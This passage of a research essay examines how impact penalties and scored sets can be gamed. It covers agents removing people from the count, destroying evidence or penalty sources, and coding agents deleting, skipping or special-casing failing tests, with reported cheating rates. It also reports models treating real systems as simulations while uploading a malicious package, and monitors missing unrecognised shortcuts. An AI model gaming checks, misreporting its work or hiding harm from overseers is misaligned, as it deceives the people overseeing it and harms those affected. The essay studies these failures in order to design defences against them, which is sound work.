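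An agent might also recognize people but conclude that they are simulated and that harming them doesn't matter. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of security exercises in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. It found that some of the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. One model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models were pursuing their assigned exercise and had no impact penalty, so the incidents are evidence only of the faulty reasoning, not of an agent using it to evade one.

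### Harm that leaves no trace

A designer could ask how much evidence the agent leaves in the world instead of relying on the agent's sensors. Armstrong and Levinstein explore this as a definition of low impact in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). For example, they argue that if all the evidence we have today can't settle whether a supposed inhabitant of nineteenth-century London existed, that person very likely had a low impact.

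To apply this to an AI system, they compare a world in which somebody switched the system on (X) with one in which the signal to switch it on failed (¬X). The penalty is

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

Here b is what was known about the world beforehand, and g is an event at a later time, perhaps 50 years on. P is the probability an ideal reasoner with access to all the data from that time would assign, and E′ is the system's own estimate of the result. R is zero if the ideal reasoner couldn't tell whether the system had ever run.

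An ideal reasoner might always be able to tell, so Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a graded version. The reasoner receives a growing random sample of the data, and the measure is the fraction it needs before one hypothesis makes the data more than ten times as likely as the other. The larger this fraction, the lower the impact. (The paper uses the fraction itself as the penalty, which gets the sign backwards, but any decreasing function of it would do.)

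This is much harder to fool than a camera. The data cover everything in the world at the later date, so a robot gains nothing by taping over its own lens, and the tape might even reveal what it did. Removing a person also usually leaves a lot of evidence, such as relatives and paperwork.

R depends on detectable traces rather than on harm. If a robot keeps a patient waiting in pain for an hour and no trace of that hour remains 50 years later, the patient adds nothing to R. The forgotten Londoner may also have suffered a great deal. Since traces raise the penalty, an agent that has already hurt somebody can lower it by destroying the evidence. The measure also penalizes an agent for helping people in any way that lasts.

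Armstrong and Levinstein also propose comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong admits that an AI system could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping such figures steady. More plausibly, it could keep steady the readings it gets from the instruments that measure them. One remedy he mentions is to give the system a good enough picture of the world that "its beliefs are really about states in the world".

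### Charging for expected harm

Hibbard had worked out a version of this remedy. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and their happiness still mattered to him. His proposal is to have an agent first infer a model of its surroundings from everything it has observed and done, and then average its utility over the hidden states that the model allows. For an impact penalty that adds up harms, this gives

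penalty = Σ E[hᵢ | history]

where hᵢ is the harm to person i, and is zero if there is no such person. Suppose the robot pushes open a heavy door and believes there is a 0.3 chance that it has hurt somebody on the other side, with a harm of 10. The unseen person contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3. Under an observation-based penalty the contribution would be 0, as it would be if the software discarded anyone whose probability was below 0.5.

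The robot can now look behind the door or drive on. If it looks, there is a 0.3 chance that it finds an injured person and the penalty becomes 10, and a 0.7 chance that it finds nobody and the penalty becomes 0. The average is 3, exactly what it would have paid without looking. In general, if S is the total harm and O is whatever the robot would see,

E[ E[S | O] ] = E[S]

This is the law of iterated expectations. Estimates go up after some observations and down after others, but their average equals the estimate the robot started with, so the robot gains nothing on average by looking away.

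The robot does better still if it looks before it pushes. Suppose it can avoid the harm by waiting, but loses 1 point each time it waits. Without looking, its best choice is to wait every time. If it looks first, it has to wait only when somebody is there, and loses 0.3 points on average.

This works because a sum treats expected harm and actual harm alike. A worst-case rule doesn't, if the software works out each person's expected harm and then takes the greatest. Suppose the robot is certain that the door has hurt one of two people, with a harm of 10, and gives each a 50% chance of being the one hurt. Each has an expected harm of 5, so the greatest is 5. Looking would show which of them was hurt and raise that figure to 10, without changing the harm to either.

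| Rule | Penalty without looking | Penalty after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the expected harms | 10 | 10 |
| Greatest expected harm | 5 | 10 |
| Double weight on the greatest expected harm | 15 | 20 |
| Expected value of the greatest harm | 10 | 10 |

Under the second rule, the robot halves its penalty by not finding out who was hurt. If it had hurt one of ten people, it would pay 1 instead of 10. The general result is

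max E[hᵢ] ≤ E[max hᵢ]

In every possible outcome, the greatest harm is at least as large as the harm to any given person, so the average greatest harm is at least as large as that person's average harm. Rules that give extra weight to whoever is worst off have a milder form of the same weakness, as the third row shows.

The last row of the table removes the incentive by changing the order of the calculation. The software finds the greatest harm in each possible outcome first and then averages over the outcomes. Iterated expectations then applies to the worst case just as it does to the sum. The price is that the software needs probabilities for combinations of harms, and 20 people who may or may not be hurt can produce more than a million combinations. (In practice it could estimate the average from a sample.)

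Under Alamdari and colleagues' worst-case formula, the robot can't drop a person from its count by looking away. But the formula is too cautious for this purpose, because it also applies the full penalty for people who almost certainly aren't there.

### When the beliefs are wrong

The law of iterated expectations rules out an expected gain from looking away only if the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose the robot's model puts the chance of hurting somebody behind the door at 0.01 when the true chance is 0.3. An unseen person then adds 0.1 to the penalty, but if the robot looks, that person adds 3 on average. Looking therefore raises the penalty by an average of 2.9 points per door, and a robot that learns by trial and error would learn not to look.

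Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures anyway, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. That is a good answer for mistakes that hurt the agent itself, but not for a robot that underestimates how many people are behind doors. The robot still delivers its parcels just as well and incurs smaller penalties, so it has no reward incentive to correct the mistake.

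Permanent removal from the robot's view is a particular problem. Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose beliefs come from a model trained to predict future observations. Representing something helps such a model predict only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If the robot shuts a patient in a room that it will never enter or hear from again, the patient no longer affects anything the robot will observe, so the model can stop representing the patient without predicting any worse. A penalty on expected harm therefore protects someone who has stepped behind a pillar better than someone the robot will never observe again.

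The software that computes the penalty also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that are both 90% confident of the same thing, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched a model from one format to the other, a penalty written for the old format would treat a person who was probably hurt as probably fine.

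An agent might also corrupt its beliefs on purpose. Everitt and colleagues argue that it has no incentive to do this if it judges every plan by its present model and assumes that its later choices will follow from that model too. The present model predicts that the people in the corridor will still be there after the agent scrambles its memory of them, so the agent gains nothing by scrambling it. Their argument requires a fixed reward function and a model that only the agent can access. It also concerns agents that plan. An agent that just repeats whatever earned more reward could drift into convenient beliefs without planning to.

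Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same worry about their own penalty, which the AI system calculates with its own probability module. If the definition of the penalty amounts to "the output of that box over there", the system can physically modify the box. Even with a more careful definition, changing how the module's inputs are processed might change what the penalty measures. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, address the problem in a footnote by assuming that the agent does not tamper with its own world model.

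A designer could freeze the module before training begins, so that nothing the agent learns can change it. But the agent could still choose what the module receives, and a frozen module couldn't learn that people in dim corridors are real. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's full history of observations and actions, which would show that the agent had turned its camera to the wall. They call this conceptually simple but perhaps impractical, because the designer needs a rule that recognizes success in every history the agent might produce. Amodei and colleagues had similarly written in 2016 that there is always a reward defined on observations and actions that is equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

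## Have trained systems changed the group they are scored on?

In several experiments, trained systems have scored better after blocking, losing or destroying part of what their designers wanted them to look after. The four main examples are small simulations from 2018 to 2022. They are therefore evidence about how optimization works, but not about current models, such as coding agents that skip tests.

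### Cars that never merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what agents do with a flawed reward as they become more capable. In one simulation, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. The agent controls how some of the cars accelerate and brake, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes without much acceleration, but the training reward uses average speed in place of commute time.

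Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

The change came suddenly at a certain network size, a shift Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The well-behaved network they used for comparison had only four artificial neurons in its hidden layer, and its driving gave no sign of what larger networks would do. The researchers also tried three automatic detectors that compared each network's actions with those of the well-behaved one. Given one acceptable and one problematic network from this task, the best detector ranked the problematic one as more suspicious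 71% of the time. The other two did so 53% and 55% of the time, little better than chance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the result and described the reward as the average speed of all cars in the simulation. A car stopped on the ramp is therefore still on the list, with a speed of zero. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, and everyone averages 20 metres per second if the ramp cars merge. If they stop instead and the highway cars speed up to 25, the average becomes

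(18 × 25 + 2 × 0)/20 = 22.5

Because the reward is an average, the agent gains by sacrificing two drivers for the other eighteen, without taking anybody off the list. If the reward were the speed of the slowest car, stopping would score zero and the agent would merge.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the experiment, agents trained on average speed had a median score of −57,380 on the true, commute-based reward. A policy that imitated human drivers scored −2,280, and agents trained directly on the true reward scored −930. The −57,380 figure depends on how long the simulation runs, because a car that never merges keeps adding to the commute time until the simulation ends.

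Pan and colleagues also tried a reward that measured speed only near the merge. They compare this to a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This test is the closest of theirs to a counted set, because a car counts only while it is near the merge. The true reward again dropped sharply once the networks were large enough. One of the researchers labelled 9 of 16 networks problematic, compared with 7 of 23 for the reward based on average speed everywhere. The labels left out ambiguous cases, so these aren't failure rates. The paper gives the scores for this test but doesn't describe the driving, so the agents may have held cars back outside the monitored stretch or done something else.

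A programmer could easily set up such a reward by accident. Flow, the simulator used in these experiments, includes a speed reward that can be limited to cars on a chosen list of road segments. This reward never goes below zero, so an agent loses reward if it ends a run early by crashing. Flow's developers had evidently considered runs that end early, but that is a different problem from leaving out cars on other segments.

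Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a remedy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so an agent that does so reaches situations that human driving almost never produces. The training objective becomes

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J is the score of policy π on the flawed reward R̃, μ records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and χ² measures how far the agent's record departs from that of the human-like policy. With the best weight λ, the true score was −1,150, about twice as good as the human-like policy. With half that weight the median was nearly as good, but results varied so much between runs that at least one must have gone badly wrong. With a quarter of it the score was −54,350.

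This remedy should work against removal to the extent that removal is unusual. A car parked on a ramp forever is very unusual. But people in a hospital take the stairs all the time, so a robot that empties a corridor may produce situations that look ordinary, and the remedy would then have little to penalize.

### Keeping newcomers out

In the ramp example, stopping would score worse than merging if the queue were long enough. Five stationary cars instead of two would be enough, because they lower the average to 450/23, or about 19.6. But a simulated ramp has a fixed length. If only two cars fit on it and the others wait outside the simulation, the average stays at 22.5 however many are waiting. Pan and colleagues don't say whether their average included cars that had yet to enter. *Cooperative Cruising* (2024), a study of highway congestion, corrects for a flaw in measuring average speed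 when vehicles enter and leave the simulation, and credits Cui and colleagues with identifying it in 2021.

Keeping someone out has the same effect on a penalty as removing them just after they arrive, so the earlier conditions for each aggregator still apply. If the penalty is an average, the agent also has a reason to bring in people it would harm less than the average. For example, if the robot has harmed three people by 2, 3 and 10 units, bringing in a visitor it does not harm lowers the average from 5 to 3.75.

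A departure charge doesn't help here because the software never records an arrival, so there is no departure to charge for. To penalize the exclusion, the designer would have to estimate who would have joined if the agent had done nothing. That is harder than noticing that someone on the list has left, because the designer may not be able to identify the missing people.

In the traffic example, the average rises mostly because the highway cars go faster without the stopped cars. Leaving the queue out of the count only keeps that gain from shrinking. Under the earlier condition for when removal benefits the agent, this is mainly G, the benefit to the agent's own task, with some H, the harm that goes uncounted. An experiment could separate the two by reporting both the queue outside the simulation and the speeds inside it.

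### Destroying the source of a penalty

The traffic agents had no impact penalty, but Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with one in *SafeLife 1.0*, using a world based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the game's grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it.

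In one task, the agent earns a point for each red cell it removes. The grid also contains green patterns, which stay as they are unless disturbed, and yellow patterns, which come from "spawners" that keep creating living cells at random. The agent loses λ points whenever a cell changes from its starting state, and gets them back if it restores the cell. Cells containing the agent or its goals are exempt. The spawners therefore add to the penalty even if the agent stands still.

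The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. The last two columns compare the long-run pattern of cells with the pattern there would have been without the agent. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that this measure is 0 if the agent disturbs nothing and 1 if it destroys every cell of that colour. For yellow cells, randomness alone produces a reading of about 0.1.

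| Penalty weight λ | Share of task completed | Disruption of green cells | Disruption of yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Agents with no penalty left the yellow patterns alone. A penalty of 0.5 raised disruption to 0.91, which is close to complete destruction. At 1.5, disruption fell to noise level, but only because the agents had almost stopped doing anything. The benchmark's safety score covers only green cells, and by that score the penalty looks like a steady improvement.

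Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the agents destroyed newly created patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state. They add that in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything. The published figures don't count destroyed spawners separately. The effect was smaller when agents had to build patterns instead of removing them. In that task, yellow disruption stayed at about 0.1 up to a penalty weight of 1.0 and reached 0.27 at 1.5.

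Destroying a spawner would lower the penalty. If a spawner keeps 20 cells away from their starting state, the penalty is 20λ. Once the agent has destroyed the spawner and cleared up those cells, only the spawner's own cell differs from its starting state, so the penalty falls by 19λ to λ. Raising λ makes this reduction larger. The sushi agent interfered with the customer's meal for a similar reason, and an inaction baseline would help here too. In a random world, though, the designer would have to compare averages over many possible futures instead of two grids.

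Cells and spawners aren't agents, and nothing in SafeLife can suffer. A destroyed spawner doesn't drop out of the count either, because its empty cell still differs from the starting state. The incentive to destroy a spawner resembles a departure charge that is too small, since a single penalty of λ ends a much larger continuing one. Similarly, a hospital robot that loses a point for every object out of place could gain by shutting out a patient who keeps moving the chairs. Even then, the patient would cause the penalty, but the penalty wouldn't measure harm to the patient.

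### Users who give up

People can also leave the count because a system serves them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service, such as speech recognition, whose developers retrain it in each round on the people then using it. For group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

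where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. In the simplest version, loss is the error rate and ν = 1 − Rₖ, so a group with an error rate of 10% loses 10% of its users each round.

If the error rates stay constant, each group settles at a size of bₖ/Rₖ. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 newcomers a round, and every user makes one request a round.

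| | Group A | Group B | All current users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Number of users | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Errors per round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Half the people who try the service belong to group B and get a wrong answer half the time. The average error rate is 30% among newcomers but only 16.7% among current users. If the developers changed the service to give both groups a 25% error rate, the average would fall for newcomers, but the developers' figure, which is the average for current users, would rise.

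Adding up the errors wouldn't reveal the problem. Under this rule, users in every group have one failed request on average before they leave, so the total settles at 2,000 errors a round whether group B's error rate is 10% or 50%. At the higher rate, group B's users reach that error sooner. To tell the two situations apart, the developers would have to count leaving as a harm in itself.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size. A single classifier could serve both about equally well, but a classifier that was ideal for one group classified the other correctly only half the time. Each round, training minimized the average loss among current users. Chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, so the next classifier favoured the other group slightly more, and the gap grew. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

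A simpler example shows when an equal split is unstable. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and the system has to give everyone the same number. Answering 0 treats both groups equally, but if loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), any small imbalance grows until the system gives one group exactly what it wants.

The training did not reward the system for driving users away. It accounted only for the current round, and the losing group shrank as a by-product. An agent's counted set can therefore shrink in a way that lowers its penalty even if the agent has no incentive to remove people. A designer who eliminated every such incentive could still end up with a penalty that omits the people harmed most.

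The researchers' remedy is distributionally robust optimization. The system trains for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the current mix, instead of for the current mix itself. In practice, it minimizes

E[ max(ℓ − η, 0)² ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. Examples with a loss below η don't count, and larger losses count disproportionately. The developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, because the examples above the threshold will tend to come from a badly served group. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up only 1% of users, its accuracy was 75%.

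Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to copy out tweets in one dialect or the other, and asked whether they would keep using the system. Nobody actually left a service; the researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. For African-American English, the robust method raised the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Satisfaction with Standard American English fell slightly.

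The method makes people less likely to leave, but it still learns only from those who are present. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that every group keeps supplying at least a minimum share of newcomers. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no algorithm can protect a group whose share of the data falls to zero. An agent that could shut out a badly served group entirely would also gain more from doing so under this objective than under a plain average, as it would under other rules that favour the worst-off.

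### Selecting for an easier audience

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined training that can reward a system for changing its audience. They simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts the clicks. It can raise that score by learning what users like or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

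The researchers built the shift in audience into the simulation. After each visit, that user type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and more loyal types visit more often. Seeing an article also makes users more interested in others like it, though this effect is slower. The experiment tested whether a change in the training method would make the shift faster or larger. Because the shift was built in, the experiment couldn't show whether recommenders drive real readers away.

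Ordinary training adjusts the recommender after each click but gives it no credit for who visits next, so the training doesn't act on the incentive to change the audience. Population-based training runs 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the audience. Every ten steps, an outer loop replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. By then, a recommender's earlier choices have affected who visits. One that has acquired a predictable audience is more likely to be accurate, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it.

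Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with each method, using matching random seeds. In most trials, the audience narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, and it narrowed faster under population-based training. That method also made the recommenders accurate sooner, so the faster shift might have been a by-product of faster learning. To check, they compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, so only fairly accurate recommenders seem to have benefited from a changed audience.

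None of the recommenders had to plan the change in its audience, or even represent that audience, because selection for accuracy was enough to produce it. In the same way, a company that tested many versions of a delivery robot and kept those with the lowest penalties could end up selecting robots that leave corridors emptier, even if each robot's training ignored who would be there later.

The researchers proposed a fix called context swapping, which rotates the systems through the different copies of the environment, so that when one system makes its surroundings easier, the next system gets the benefit. They first tried it on a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point on the next turn. An agent trained to care only about its immediate reward should refuse to cooperate, and under ordinary training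 agents did refuse. Under population-based training with a large population, they often cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far the audience shifted under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the audiences become less alike over time and a good recommendation for one becomes a bad one for another. Hospital wards also differ, so a robot that moved between them every few minutes would have trouble learning any of them.

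This experiment matches the structure of the problem well, because a user who stops visiting no longer affects the score. But the score measures accuracy, not harm, and a reader who gives up on a bad news feed may be better off.

### The missing combination

None of these experiments gave an agent both a penalty for harming others and a way to remove them from the count. SafeLife had a penalty but nobody to harm. The traffic agents harmed other drivers to increase a reward based on speed, and at least some of the drivers they blocked stayed in the average. Pan and colleagues also mention a hide-and-seek experiment in which the agents collecting the reward were the ones that left the play area. These were the hiders, who had no penalty for leaving and learned to run away endlessly.

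The traffic and SafeLife agents found these shortcuts through trial and error, without any hint from their designers. It is therefore reasonable to expect that an agent would also learn to remove others from the group it is scored on if it could and the reward were high enough, but these experiments don't demonstrate it.

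## Is this specification gaming, and do current models drop the cases they fail?

Researchers call shortcuts like these specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

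Removing people from the counted set fits the definition of specification gaming if the penalty falls by more than the harm does. When the delivery robot causes people to take the stairs, its penalty goes down and their delay goes up. But people can also leave the counted set for good reasons. If the robot tells a visitor that the lift is working again, she leaves the corridor and arrives sooner, as the designer would have wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and say that there is no objective way to separate them. Checking what happened to people after they left the counted set helps to judge a removal, but the penalty no longer records this.

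*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy, the reward a designer uses in place of the true one, unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. The recorded score in Craft World fails this test once the acting agent can expel the other agent. Suppose α₂ is 0.5 and the true reward includes the 100 points that the second agent loses by never getting a box. If the acting agent expels the second agent instead of returning the key, the recorded score rises from −41.5 to −27.5, but the true score falls from −41.5 to −77.5. Without the expel action, the recorded and true scores are the same for all three policies, so the proxy can't be hacked. Giving an agent one more ability can therefore make a sound penalty hackable, even if the penalty's formula stays the same.

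### A scope error that the agent can enlarge

Pan and colleagues, whose traffic agents parked cars on a ramp, sort flawed rewards by what is wrong with them. The table applies their categories to the delivery robot. The last column gives the number of their nine flawed rewards for which the true reward fell as they trained more capable agents.

| Error | What is wrong | Example in the hospital corridor | True reward fell |
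|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | The reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions | A minute's delay costs too little compared with a parcel | 1 of 4 |
| Concept | The reward measures something else in place of what matters | The penalty measures distance from people instead of delay | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The reward covers too small a domain, such as one place or period | The penalty covers only delays in the corridor | 1 of 1 |

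Leaving out a person who has been harmed is a scope error, and as in Craft World, a higher weight can't correct it. In the researchers' example of a city that monitors only its highways, traffic can move to other roads, but drivers can't remove roads from the city's list of monitored roads. But an acting agent can change a counted set built from sensors or a learned model. The set may at first include everyone the robot affects, so a check before deployment would find no scope error. The error begins when the robot first removes someone from the set, and it grows with each later removal.

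Krakovna and colleagues trace this to designers' common assumption that an agent's actions can't affect its task specification. The assumption is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world. For a counted set of agents, it can be false even in a simulator, as the expel action shows.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

An agent may never act on the incentive a hackable penalty creates. Pan and colleagues trained small and large networks on the same reward, and only the larger ones learned to stop the cars. Krakovna and colleagues had warned that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

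However, more capable agents don't always game specifications more, because they can find more loopholes but also need them less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with some tests the agents could see and others they couldn't. All the models came close to passing every visible test, but the stronger models did better on the withheld ones.

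An agent can also remove cases from its own scoring for reasons unrelated to the score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents programming problems along with tests that the agents could edit. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted test files in 3.4% of the 145 problems with sound tests. Its solution was correct in each of these cases, so it gained nothing by deleting them. The researchers think it had learned in training to clean up after itself.

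An experimenter could tell whether removing people from the count is gaming or a by-product by varying whether it lowers the penalty. If the penalty is an average, a robot that has learned to exploit it should drive away people it has harmed more than average and keep the others around. A robot that just drives badly would scare off both groups. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, made a similar comparison with coding agents and found that cheating almost disappeared when the tests were sound.

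### Deleting the tests that fail

Coding agents provide the closest current evidence, because their score comes from a list of cases that they can often edit. The cases are unit tests, short programs that each run a piece of code and check the result against the correct one. Suppose an agent's code passes 90 of 100 tests. If the agent deletes the ten that fail, or sets them to be skipped, the pass rate rises to 100% but the bugs remain. Many training setups give a reward only if every test passes. This works like a worst-case penalty, so an agent with two failing tests gains nothing by removing only one.

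Three teams that train coding agents have published figures. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faults in software projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed the training runs of its Qwen-Turbo model. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small model tested on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. The table compares their figures with those of Gomez and of Gabor and colleagues, who tested finished models.

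| Source | Model and task | Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repairing software projects, before any defences | Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Qwen Team | Qwen-Turbo on similar repairs, with some known loopholes closed | Tampering with tests, including adding skips | 3.69% |
| Qwen Team | The same | Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% |
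| *FrogNano* | A model with 4 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified | Attempting to cheat, mostly by weakening tests | About 2–3% |
| Gomez | Eight frontier models on nine problems with faulty tests | Editing test files | 9.7% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Gemini CLI on 145 problems with sound tests | Editing test files, apart from deletions | 0.7% |

Not all of these percentages measure cheating, because honest programmers also edit tests, for example when they deliberately change what a function returns. In the FrogNano analysis, a simple filter flagged about a fifth of runs as suspicious, and language-model judges cleared most of them. Du and colleagues classify test edits as exploiting a shortcut, but they report only a range, and its upper end may include some honest edits.

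Tampering didn't seem to help Qwen-Turbo. It solved 60% of its training tasks overall, but only 47% when it tampered with the tests and 41% when it tampered with the software that runs them. This may be because the team had closed some loopholes, or because agents tamper mostly when they are already failing. The figures can't separate the two explanations.

Gomez's problems had tests that rejected valid answers or were otherwise faulty. Across four versions of the experiment, agents edited test files in 95 of 1,440 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 85 of these, and four of the eight models never edited the tests. In 70 of the 95 runs, the agent's solution was correct. Only ten edits got a wrong answer accepted, all by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs. The rates are probably too high for frontier models in general, because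 Gomez had screened out six models that cheated in fewer than 8% of trial runs.

Some models cheat without removing any tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of tasks in one version based on SWE-bench and 76% in another. Claude models from 2025 cheated mainly by modifying the tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tried newer Claude models on simpler tasks from the same benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. None left an edited test behind, although the rules allowed edits. They added special cases to their code to satisfy the contradictory test. A special case leaves the test on the list but falsifies its result, so it is closer to fooling a sensor than to removing the test.

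Small changes to the instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only one of 60 when Ghosh told it not to write special cases. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents told not to write special cases did so in 4 of 68 runs. Agents who were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted did so in 30 of 68. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

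### Keeping the list out of reach

Du and colleagues now withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes to test files. Zhong and colleagues compared similar defences on tasks based on SWE-bench. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests and the original files were restored before scoring, performance on those tasks recovered. Editing the tests no longer helped agents, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

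A designer could protect the counted set in a similar way. A separate computer could record who was in the corridor when the robot arrived, in a file that the robot can't change. But a grader can run a restored test at any time and get a result. After a name is restored, somebody still has to find out what happened to that person before the harm can be measured, and entering a zero until then would bring the loophole back.

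A protected list also protects only the items on it. The software that grades FrogNano restores a specific list of test files, so if an agent weakens a test in another file, the change stays in place during grading and may hide a fault. Somebody who enters the corridor after the computer has written its file would also be unprotected.

Hiding the list would work less well for a robot than for a coding agent. The robot has to see people to avoid delaying them, so even if it didn't know which of them the penalty counted, it could lower the penalty by clearing everyone out of the corridor.

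Withheld checks are more useful for measuring the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the visible and withheld scores widened as programs got longer. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Some of this gap comes from ordinary failures to make parts work together, but one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. A hospital could make a similar measurement by interviewing a random sample of the day's visitors, including those who took the stairs, and comparing their delays with the robot's records. The sample would have to be varied enough to include unusual harms. In three of Gabor and colleagues' runs, the withheld tests covered the problem so poorly that Claude Code passed them with a solution that didn't work in general.

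Giving agents a way to report a problem or ask for help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting faulty tests and a written policy against cheating, which together reduced test edits from 35 to 15 in 360 runs, but the number of edits that got a wrong answer accepted did not fall (two before, three after). Similarly, a delivery robot that can't get through without delaying somebody could call a porter.

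None of these experiments involved removing people from a count, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often a model would do that. A model might treat a patient with more care than a test file. Many of the edits Gomez recorded also changed tests that were wrong, which is like a robot correctly removing a coat stand from its list of people.

Defences that make removal useless may not stop agents from trying it. In the FrogNano analysis, attempts to cheat stayed at around 2 to 3% even though none of them earned any reward. Training does little to discourage an action that leaves the score unchanged. Removing tests for no gain hardly matters, because tests have no interests and the grader can restore them. But a patient whom a robot drives out of a corridor still has to leave, even if the robot gains nothing.

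The Qwen Team monitored training runs and penalized suspicious behaviour, which was mostly looking up existing fixes. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that the model passed using a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The same monitor supplied both the penalties and these figures, so any shortcut it didn't recognize would go unpenalized and uncounted. A robot that loses points only for removals its software can detect might likewise learn to remove people in ways the software misses.

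## What do elections and school testing show about choosing who is counted?

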